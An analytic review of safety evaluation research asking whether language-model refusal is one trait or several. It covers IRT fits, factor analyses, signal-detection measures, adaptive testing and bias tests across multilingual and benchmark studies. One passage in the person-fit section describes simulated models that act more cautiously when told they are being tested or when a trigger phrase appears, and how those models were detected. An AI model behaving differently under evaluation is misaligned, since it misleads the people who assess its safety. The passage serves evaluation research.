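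Anchors need more thought for wordings than for languages. It is tempting to leave some prompts unchanged and call those the anchors. Unchanged prompts are useful for detecting updates to the models, but they can't separate γ from τ, because in a fresh conversation a rewording of one request has no way of affecting another. Anchors for that purpose have to be reworded too, and there must be a reason to expect that the rewording does nothing special to them. If the study replaces alarming verbs with neutral ones, for example, suitable anchors might be requests whose harm is obvious from the object and not from the verb. The researcher should choose them in advance and then repeat the analysis with a different set. (A change that surrounds every prompt, such as a system prompt for a customer-service application, is another matter. There the requests can stay word for word the same, although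 even so the setting may affect some of them more than others.)

Three rewordings of 300 requests give 900 values of τ, about 45 of which would pass a 5% test by chance alone. Registering a few contrasts before collecting data avoids choosing among the 900 afterwards. The analysis should also account for the data and training methods shared by models from the same developer, because 60 such models provide less information than 60 independent test-takers.

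Good contrasts to test are those for which the views predict different results. If refusal is one stable trait, γ may be large, but δ should be small and models should keep the same order across wordings. If models react to surface cues, removing a particular word should produce similar values of τ in every request that contained it, harmful or not. If models differ in which cues they react to, δ should be large, or some flips should be specific to one model and one request. The formula has no term for such flips.

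## The view that refusal is one trait

If refusal is one trait, a model that is strict about weapons should also be strict about fraud, drugs and harassment. It may refuse some topics more often than others, because items differ in difficulty. But roughly the same models should be the strictest on every topic, and one number per model should predict much of what each will refuse.

One reason to expect refusal to be a single trait is that developers usually teach a model to decline many kinds of harmful request in the same process, so stronger training could plausibly raise refusals of every kind. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, reports that refusal and compliance stay stable within a model family across generations and sizes, and attributes this to the training that follows text prediction. Researchers who study how networks work internally have also found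 signals that many kinds of refusal share.

The most detailed evidence comes from the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues. Their formula from the previous section allows both prompts and models to vary between languages, but it has no term for a model that tends to refuse requests about drugs and answer requests about weapons. If models differed much in this way, the formula should predict their replies poorly.

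### The multilingual study

Safety testers usually report the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful reply, often called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are between unlike things or use measurements of low validity. A difference between 10% in Swahili and 20% in English could come from the model, the language or a few badly translated prompts. Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate these causes.

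The 315 prompts came from MultiJail, a dataset written in English and translated into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The 16 models, run in 61 configurations, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language. GPT-5.2 scored the replies, and the analysis reduced its scores to safe or unsafe. Two human evaluators checked a sample of 300 replies and agreed with these labels 93% and 97% of the time. The trait θ is therefore a tendency to reply safely, which on harmful prompts mostly means refusing.

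Apart from the 40 anchors, each of the 275 prompts has a value of τ in each of nine languages. Those 2,475 values are enough to fit almost any pattern after the fact. To guard against this, the model uses a horseshoe prior, which treats most of them as likely to be near zero but hardly shrinks the few large values that the data support. An ordinary bell-shaped prior would shrink those too.

The fitted terms differ in size, on the scale of θ:

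| Term | What it captures | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| θ | differences between configurations | standard deviation 0.70 |
| γ | a language, for all prompts and models | up to about 0.7 |
| δ | one configuration in one language | standard deviation 0.38 |
| τ | one prompt in one language | median 0.46, ignoring sign; largest 8.56 |

The standard deviation of δ is more than half that of the trait itself, which is large if refusal is one stable trait. Because δ is zero in the reference language, θ is a configuration's level in that language, which was English in the main analysis. The models' rankings still carried over fairly well when the team refitted the statistical model with each of the other languages as the reference, correlating at 0.88 on average.

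### How many dimensions

The team counted traits more directly by comparing configurations across MultiJail's 18 categories of harm. Configurations that were safer in one category tended to be safer in the others. Factor analysis summarises these correlations with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each dimension accounts for. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the conventional threshold of 3 for treating data as unidimensional. On a second multilingual dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, only just above the threshold.

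The threshold is lenient. If every pair of 18 categories had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 17r and all the others 1 − r. A correlation of 0.1 would give 2.7 / 0.9, a ratio of 3, and a correlation of 0.8 would give a ratio of 73. Zhang and colleagues describe the correlations in their data as high, so a ratio of 7.37 suggests one dominant dimension with something left over, though some of the remainder may be noise. Overlap between categories may also have raised the ratio. Many prompts have several tags (the 100 prompts with the largest values of τ have 138 tags in total), and a prompt that counts towards both "weapons" and "violence" makes those categories look more alike than they are.

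A second check is whether the residuals, meaning what remains after the model has accounted for the trait, are correlated across prompts. If drug requests had a trait of their own, a configuration that was unexpectedly lax on one of them would tend to be unexpectedly lax on the others. The average correlation between residuals was 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different ones, both well below 0.2, the usual cutoff for a worrying dependence. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, because the check tests directly for the pattern that separate traits would produce. However, an average correlation near zero could still hide a few clusters of dependent prompts. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar warning about a related statistic, that a high average correlation between items can conceal several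 dimensions. The dataset's designers also chose the categories, and a second trait might follow some other division, such as blunt versus roundabout requests.

The third check is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 categories by difficulty for each configuration and measured how well the rankings agreed, which came to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as reassurance that the single dimension is not just a by-product of models refusing nearly everything. But if one trait drove all the replies, and items discriminated about equally, the same categories should be hard for every configuration. Only requests for personal information fit that pattern, as the safest category for nearly all configurations. All 18 categories have safe rates between 86.5% and 97.8%, so chance alone would reshuffle many of the ranks, and it is unclear how much of the disagreement reflects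 real differences between models.

Chance variation between replies can also hide a single trait. In the team's single-trait simulation, the first dimension grew from 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt to 73% with ten. The Spearman-Brown formula from test theory explains the increase. If a share s of the variation in single replies comes from the trait and the rest is noise, the trait's share in an average of n replies is ns / (1 + (n − 1)s). With s = 0.24 and n = 10, this gives 2.4 / 3.16, or 76%, close to the simulated figure. A researcher who collects one reply per prompt could therefore find a weak first dimension and conclude that refusal has no common core, even when it is a single trait. This is a good answer to critics who rely on single replies, but not to evidence of a second dimension that remains after averaging.

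A nearly unidimensional test can still measure two traits. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined a large exam-style benchmark by giving each model one ability for science and technical subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but including both predicted held-out answers better than using a single ability. The improvement was tiny, about 0.0003 units of log-likelihood per answer, though far too large to be due to chance. Researchers can ignore such a second trait when ranking models, but not when explaining what causes the answers. Much of the disagreement over whether refusal is "one trait" may come from confusing these two purposes.

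### How much one number predicts

Zhang and colleagues also hid part of the data and tried to predict it. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe reply was given a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Predictor | Random replies hidden | One language hidden | One developer hidden |
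|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration's overall safe rate | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Prompt's safe rate in that language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| IRT model without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| IRT model with τ | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

Defenders of the view would cite the first column, where pooling the results instead of averaging them gives 0.940 with the τ terms and 0.888 without. The τ terms allow particular prompts to behave unusually in particular languages, which noticeably improves the predictions without adding a second trait to the models. This supports the idea that many departures from a single trait come from the items.

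But most of the predictive power comes from the prompts. Predicting only from how often a prompt drew safe replies in a given language scores 0.894, while predicting only from the configuration's own rate scores 0.701. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found the same imbalance in 172 models and 22 datasets, most of them tests of ability. They also found that replacing a single trait level with a separate one for each dataset raised the AUC on hidden answers from 0.83 to 0.87.

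When the team hid a whole language, the IRT model scored 0.875. It had no τ for that language, so it relied on its estimates for the models and prompts from the other languages. The result is impressive if refusal depends on a request's meaning and not its wording. The comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the predictors that scored 0.500 had no data for the hidden language. A fairer baseline would have been the prompt's average safe rate in the other nine languages, which was not tested. When the team hid a whole developer, the simple prompt rate beat the IRT model, because the remaining data provided no way to place that developer's models on the scale.

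The estimates are also stable. When the team split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of trait levels correlated at 0.995 and the two sets of τ at 0.904, so the unusual prompts are not unusual by chance. But stability doesn't show how many traits the estimates reflect, since the average of someone's height and income would be just as stable if one measured both carefully.

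### Where the languages part ways

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English, although many researchers expected safety to be worst in languages with little training data. The pattern was strongest in Grok models that answer without first reasoning at length, which gave unsafe replies 35% of the time in English and 19% in Bengali. Grok's reasoning versions gave far fewer unsafe replies, but still more in English (10%) than in Bengali (7%).

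Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models had said nothing harmful in Bengali simply because they did not understand it. They had another model look for replies that showed incomprehension. Removing those replies, along with requests that the provider's system had blocked, changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The reversal also appeared in XSafety, which was translated by a different method. The team has not identified the mechanism, but suspects that developers set different targets for helpfulness and safety.

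This finding weakens the view without refuting it. If a Grok model is more permissive in English on every topic, refusal could still be one trait within each language, though the model's overall level of refusal would differ between languages.

The prompts are outliers for more varied reasons. Native speakers rated the 945 Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme τ, compared with about two expected by chance. One changed a question about drugging someone's drink into a question about secretly drinking it. Another changed a question about which drugs to sell to children into one about medicine. Models that answered these prompts more readily were responding sensibly to a different request. Translation quality explains little of τ overall because most translations were good.

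The speakers then looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 and none in the other 18. Some of the 12 mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI, and five also sounded less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language. Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible contributor, which seems right for a sample this small. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) separates content from language in a similar way, and uses this to identify questions that depend on culture-specific knowledge.

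Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest values of τ cluster in concrete kinds of harm, with theft at the top. The theft result depends heavily on one prompt, a request about hot-wiring a car. Theft has 18 of the 100 largest values, with an average of 4.0, and that prompt supplies at least eight of them. Without those eight, the average would be about 2.1, among the lowest of any category. Language and category together explain only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of it is specific to individual prompts, which is consistent with the one-trait view. Some of the variation may even come from the English originals, because the main pattern in τ raised or lowered a prompt's values in all nine translations at once, as would happen if the English wording were the unusual one.

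### Sixteen models from five developers

The 61 configurations are mostly the same models at different settings of randomness. Changing the setting barely changed a model's trait level, with an average standard deviation of 0.035 within a model against 0.70 across all configurations. For counting traits, the sample size is therefore closer to 16 than 61, and six of those 16 models came from Google.

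Zhang and colleagues checked for this by refitting the model with one configuration for each of the 16 models. No model moved by more than one place in the ranking, six of the 16 (38%) still did worst in English, and theft still had the largest τ. So the repeats did not distort the results for individual models. But the check provides little evidence about how many dimensions refusal has, because 16 models are too few for a factor analysis of 18 categories. Data from 16 test-takers can vary along at most 15 dimensions, regardless of the true number.

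Refusal could also look like one trait because many of the models share a developer. Suppose one developer trains all its models to be cautious on every topic and another trains all its models to be permissive. Their results would show a strong general dimension even if refusing on drugs and refusing on weapons were separate traits that a developer could adjust independently. The dimension would reflect the choices of five companies, and a sixth with unusual priorities could produce models that don't fit it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found stability within model families, so this concern is not only theoretical.

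The data also contain few unsafe replies. Even in child abuse, the category with the lowest safe rate, 86.5% of replies were safe, so the estimates rely on a minority of prompts and on the more permissive models. The paper describes all the models as closed-source, and most are small, fast versions that their developers have since replaced. Closed services may also put filters in front of the model, so some refusals may come from those filters.

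Finally, the prompts in the multilingual study are meant to be harmful, so the single trait it measures, if there is one, is a tendency to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English versions as looking benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card, but these do not replace a proper set of harmless requests. A general tendency to refuse should also show up as over-refusal, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03).

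### Adaptive testing

If one number describes a model's refusals, estimating it should not take thousands of prompts. Adaptive tests can estimate a person's ability with few questions because they give harder questions to people who answer well and easier ones to people who don't. A question that someone is certain to get right gives no information about their ability.

In the two-parameter model, the usefulness of an item for a model at level θ is its Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the scored response. With a = 1.5 and a model at θ = 1, the second wording of the filing-cabinet request (b = 1) has P = 0.5 and information of 0.56. The first wording (b = 0) has P = 0.82 and information of 0.34. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions (b = −3) has P = 0.998 and information of 0.0056. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the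 total information, so a standard error of 0.30 would take 20 items like the second wording or about 2,000 like the blunt request.

An adaptive test starts with an estimate of θ, gives the most informative item, updates the estimate after the reply, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced this procedure for tests of language models' abilities. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues extended it to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), fitting the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. To test the method, they repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the others, and compared the adaptive ranking of the ten with their ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of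 random items did.

| Benchmark | Total items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The savings run from 80% on SimpleSafetyTests to 99.9% on AIR-Bench, where six prompts replaced 5,694. In their conference abstract, Spagliardi and colleagues put the largest saving at 99.7%. A fixed short list of informative items, the same for every model, saved nearly as much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their efficiency results agree. In an earlier simulation on AIR-Bench, Truong and colleagues needed 31 adaptive questions to reach 95% reliability, and a much smaller bank of questions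 could not match this. *Raising the Bar* (2024), which generates new items during an adaptive test of models' values, warns that overly simple questions lead to overestimated trait levels. A refusal test containing only blunt requests would have this flaw.

The method can also separate models with similar raw scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time, but their trait levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These finer distinctions deserve some caution, because a model that scores 0.999 on 1,000 items has failed only one, so its exact trait level depends on very few replies.

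The gains from choosing items carefully do not extend to every benchmark. On HarmBench, random items did as well as carefully chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random items did much better, and reached 0.90 with about 556 items. Only 29 models took SafetyBench, which left 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items. Many items probably seemed to discriminate sharply only by chance, and a procedure that looks for sharp discrimination will select them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item properties when there are few models or their trait levels are not normally distributed. It is also possible that SafetyBench's most discriminating items measure something narrower than the whole benchmark, which would count against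 a single trait.

Even when a short test recovers the ranking of models, that does not show that one trait produced the ranking. A benchmark might be half weapons questions and half medical questions. If model A refuses 90% of the first and 50% of the second, and model B does the reverse, both refuse 70% overall. A short test with a few well-chosen items from each half would correctly show a tie, but the tie would be a poor guide to how either model will respond to the next weapons question. These experiments try to recover the total score, which exists however many traits contribute to it. Trait levels computed from the full benchmarks matched the raw scores almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, but this is unsurprising because both are sums of the same replies with different weights. Truong and colleagues' simulation could not have revealed a second trait either, because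 it gave each simulated test-taker only one.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe. A model that knows no biology therefore gets a very safe score without refusing anything. The one-trait formula still fits these data about as well as it fits the refusal benchmarks, and the adaptive test reduces the number of questions needed for both.

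A more demanding test would estimate a model's level from one benchmark and use it to predict the model's replies on another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* included such a test for abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues left it out because, they argued, safety benchmarks target different dimensions of harm rather than one underlying competence. They added that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it reads.

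## The view that refusal is several traits

If refusal is several traits, a single score averages tendencies that don't always vary together. It may also make fair items look biased towards one developer. These problems can arise even if the traits are correlated. Height and weight are correlated in people, but a doctor who needs a patient's weight can't use the average of the two.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

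The broadest evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks. They collected one reply per item at the least random setting. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight trait levels. Then, using only the 134 language models with a valid score on every item, they looked for a small number of underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations among the eight sets of levels.

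One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. A standard index of fit rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, passing the usual cutoff of 0.95. The team named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (negative) | – |
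| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal benchmark, has a negative loading on strictness, so models high on this factor tend to score badly on it. The loading is negative because OR-Bench-Hard gives points for answering, whereas HarmBench gives them for refusing. Trait levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with levels on OR-Bench-Hard.

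Averaging the three benchmarks' unadjusted scores therefore cancels much of what they share. When the team reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the models' ranking by average score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

This part of the result supports the several-trait view less than it appears to. If a score of 1 meant "refused" on every item, OR-Bench-Hard would load positively, and the factor would be a general readiness to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. This is close to what the one-trait view predicts. The case for several traits therefore depends on the other two factors, and both have problems.

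Truthfulness is not a kind of refusal, so its independence from strictness is unsurprising. Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, is a more surprising member of the same factor as truthfulness. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) notes that Do-Not-Answer distinguishes six kinds of response, including correcting a premise and giving qualified advice. If the benchmark's classifier labels such replies as safe, its scores partly reflect accuracy.

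The contextual harm factor may come from the scoring method. AdvBench, like HarmBench, was designed to test refusal of harmful requests, but the analysis grouped it with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark of the eight that the team scored by text matching. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a similar design or score format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Rescoring AdvBench with a language-model judge would show whether the factor remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the labels were "eyeballed carefully" and need more validation.

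They are also unsure whether there are two factors or three. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data of the same size, retained three in one version and two in another. They then fitted statistical models to the individual items, without assuming that each benchmark measures one trait. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out language models' responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two dimensions. They rejected a single dimension for the whole suite in every version.

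Other collections of safety tests show even less sign of measuring a single trait. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlate weakly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 18 models on tests of AI agents, which act through software tools. The main dimension accounted for 41% to 49% of the variance, depending on the method, but parallel analysis on the ranks retained no factor, because random data from so few models would often produce a dimension that large.

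### Strictness and discernment

Harmless requests provide a better argument for a second trait. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests may be good at recognising harm, or it may refuse anything that looks risky. The two traits are therefore strictness, which is how readily a model refuses, and discernment, which is how well its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measure the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Then

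d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The statistic d′ measures discernment, and a higher value means better separation. The criterion c measures strictness in reverse, so a lower value means the model refuses more readily. Three invented models show the difference.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
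| C | 98% | 16% | 3 | −0.5 |

B is just a stricter version of A. C is also stricter, but it is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A benchmark containing only harmful requests would give B and C the same score, although B would refuse half of its users' harmless questions.

The one-trait formula cannot represent this difference. If all items have the same discrimination a, the gap in log-odds between refusing a harmful item and refusing a harmless one is a(b_harmless − b_harmful). This gap does not depend on the trait level θ, so every model should separate the two items equally well. If discrimination varies between items, the gap can change with θ, but two models at the same θ must still have the same gap. Models that are equally strict overall but differ in discernment therefore need a second trait to describe them.

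Models do differ in discernment. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open-weight models on the same 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, a benchmark that contrasts harmful requests with safe ones that merely sound sensitive. Their d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. (Three leading closed models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few for a reliable ranking.)

The researchers also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and c shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller, and their direction varied between models. Prompts that stressed answering gave a d′ of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for prompts that stressed evidence. A change of 0.25 in c moves both refusal rates by 0.25 on the z scale, while a change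 of 0.21 in d′ moves each by about 0.1, in opposite directions. Strictness therefore seems easier to change by instruction than d′, which is further evidence that the two are separate.

The absolute values of d′ are less reliable. A small language model labelled the replies, and on a sample of 105 its final labels matched a human rater's 69% of the time. The analysis also counts offering a safe alternative to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, so d′ understates how well a model that does this distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

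The distinction may resolve a conflict over whether stricter models refuse more harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they clearly do, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. Rearranging the two definitions gives z(H) = −c + d′/2 and z(F) = −c − d′/2, and from these it follows that

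covariance of z(H) and z(F) = variance of c − ¼ × variance of d′

Differences in strictness move the two refusal rates in the same direction, while differences in discernment move them in opposite directions. If both rates vary by the same amount on the z scale, a correlation of 0.7 between them means that strictness accounts for 85% of the variation, and a correlation of zero means that it accounts for half. Both findings can therefore be correct for their own sets of models.

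The 21 open-weight models varied in discernment. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation across 72 models (−0.10), but it found signs of a trade-off within model families. One would expect this if models from the same family have similar discernment and differ mainly in strictness.

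Experiments on models' internal activity fit this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified several directions in a model's internal activity that are linked to refusal, some for safety and others for requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. Shifting the activity along any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

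### Person-fit

Factor analysis is used to find several traits across a whole pool of models, while person-fit statistics check whether a single model departs from the one-trait pattern. Test-makers use person-fit statistics to catch cheating and careless answers. Suppose that, at a model's estimated trait level, the probability of refusal is 0.9 for one item and 0.1 for another. The probability of refusing only the first is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability of refusing only the second is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both patterns contain one refusal, but the second is very surprising. A person-fit statistic adds up this surprise over the whole test and compares the total with the amount expected by chance.

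Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the method to detect models that behave differently when someone is testing them. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every HarmBench item, in others only to the category in which the model was weakest, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, because a model that becomes stricter everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model. Comparing the model's trait level with an earlier estimate catches most of those runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

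The important case for the dispute over traits is extra caution in one category. A model with a separate, stricter trait for weapons would look the same in the results as a model instructed to be careful about weapons during a test. A flag shows that one number describes the model badly, but not why. The study also can't show how many ordinary models have uneven profiles, because the cutoff fixed the share of flagged models at 10% in advance.

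### Traits within a single benchmark

The main analysis of the eight benchmarks gives each benchmark one trait level, so it can't reveal separate traits within a benchmark. Stewart and colleagues looked for such traits in HarmBench, using published scores for 81 models on 398 items. They chose HarmBench because its average pass rate was 67%, while almost every model passed almost every item on the three similar datasets in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard.

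They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would score about 0.63.

| Items | Model of the responses | Held-out log-loss |
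|---|---|---|
| All | One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| All | One trait, equal discrimination | 0.330 |
| All | One trait, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| All | Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 |
| All | Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 |
| Without copyright | One trait, two-parameter | 0.293 |
| Without copyright | Two traits, by type of request | 0.278 |

The best one-trait model in the main comparison had a loss of 0.322. It includes a third parameter for each item, a floor below which the probability of passing can't fall. Giving each language model separate trait levels for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests reduced the loss to 0.258. This is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct outcome from 72% to 77%. The three-trait model had a lower loss than the one-trait model in every split.

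Much of the improvement comes from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, however permissive it is. Levels on copyright correlated at only 0.45 with levels on direct requests and 0.60 with levels on requests inside scenarios, while levels on the two kinds of request correlated at 0.79 with each other.

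Without the copyright items, the gap shrank to 0.293 against 0.278, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 75% and 76%. Using two traits still gave the better result in all five splits, so the gap is probably not due to how the data were split. But someone who only wants to rank models could ignore a gap this small. The team says the gap supports some remaining structure but does not establish two distinct attributes. A model may comply with a request inside a story because it applies a looser standard to fiction, or because it fails to keep track of the request.

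In the first row of the table, the one-trait two-parameter model (0.470) did much worse than the model with equal discrimination (0.330), which is a special case of it. The two-parameter model also fitted the training data worse, which overfitting would not explain. Without the penalty for extra parameters, the published AIC values give a misfit (−2 times the log-likelihood) of about 24,100 for the two-parameter model and 16,200 for the simpler one. The two-parameter model could have matched the simpler model's fit by setting all discriminations equal. The team used an approximate method and kept the best of 20 starting points, but this evidently did not find the best solution.

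The figure of 0.470 should therefore not count against the one-trait view. The other comparisons are more reliable. When all items had equal discrimination, moving from one trait to three lowered the loss from 0.330 to 0.263, almost the same improvement as in the main comparison. Still, a well-fitted two-parameter model might have had a loss below 0.322, which would have narrowed the gap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also had trouble with this kind of model. When they fitted it without extra constraints to two halves of their pool, the 25 items that discriminated best on AdvBench in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Constraints that discourage extreme values raised this share to 68%.

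### How mixing can look like unfairness

Fair items can look biased when a test mixes traits, as geometry questions can in a test that is mostly algebra. Suppose a test has 200 direct requests and 100 copyright requests. One of developer A's models refuses 150 direct requests (75%) and 50 copyright requests (50%), while one of developer B's refuses 120 (60%) and 80 (80%). Both refuse 200 in total, so a DIF test that matches models on total refusals treats them as equally strict. If the developers' other models follow the same pattern, direct requests will seem easier for A's models to refuse, and copyright requests easier for B's. Matching models on direct requests alone would remove the apparent bias in those requests.

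This mixing may explain why most of the DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic models disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched within each type of request. The number of flagged items fell from 13 to one by the Mantel-Haenszel test and from 17 to two by logistic regression. When they matched by subject instead, most subjects had no flagged items, but cybercrime still had two by Mantel-Haenszel and four by logistic regression.

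These results are consistent with mixing but don't prove it, because narrower matching can also hide real differences. If one developer trained its models to resist a kind of fictional framing that most scenario items use, those models would get a higher level on the scenario trait. The items would then no longer be flagged, because the trait levels would already account for the difference. That difference could be called a separate trait or a bias shared by a group of items, depending on what the items were meant to measure, which can't be determined from the replies.

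Some differences remain after the narrower matching. The counts above use the strict cutoff from the team's simulations. With an ordinary 5% cutoff for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 of the 398 items under the single score and 50 after matching by type of request. Chance would produce about 20, though this number is uncertain because models from one developer share so much of their training. Mixing types of request may therefore explain much of the apparent unfairness between the two developers, but probably not all of it.

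### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues concluded in their multilingual study that refusal is mainly one trait. Their study differs from the other two in almost every part of its design.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 315 harmful prompts in ten languages | 5,067 from eight benchmarks | 398 from HarmBench |
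| Replies or scores per item | 10 in each language | 1 | 1 |
| Judge | one language model | each benchmark's own | two language models |
| Models | 16, in 61 configurations | 134 | 81 |
| Main result | first eigenvalue 7.37 times the second | one factor explains 47%, three explain 77% | three traits predict better than one |

The choice of items probably matters most. The multilingual study's 18 categories do not include copyright, and its dataset has no separate sets of harmless requests or questions about truth, so it leaves out most of what produced additional factors in other studies. The examples that Zhang and colleagues print are short, direct questions, which Stewart and colleagues would have put under a single trait. When Stewart and colleagues divided HarmBench by subject instead, levels on the subjects other than copyright mostly correlated at 0.65 to 0.85. So a model that is strict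 about chemical weapons tends to be strict about harassment too, as Zhang and colleagues found. The studies agree fairly well about direct harmful requests but disagree about how much else "refusal" should cover.

The studies also used different statistical tests. Zhang and colleagues tested whether one factor dominates, and took a first eigenvalue more than three times the second as sufficient. Stewart and colleagues tested whether adding factors improves prediction. The same data can pass both tests. The correlations between the three HarmBench traits (0.79, 0.60 and 0.45) give a first eigenvalue of 2.24 and a second of 0.57, a ratio of 3.9, so HarmBench would also count as unidimensional by Zhang and colleagues' rule. The comparison is rough, because the ratio depends on how many categories the researcher starts with, but it shows that finding one dominant factor does not establish that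 one factor is enough. The eight-benchmark suite is a clearer case, since a single factor leaves more than half of the variance between models unexplained.

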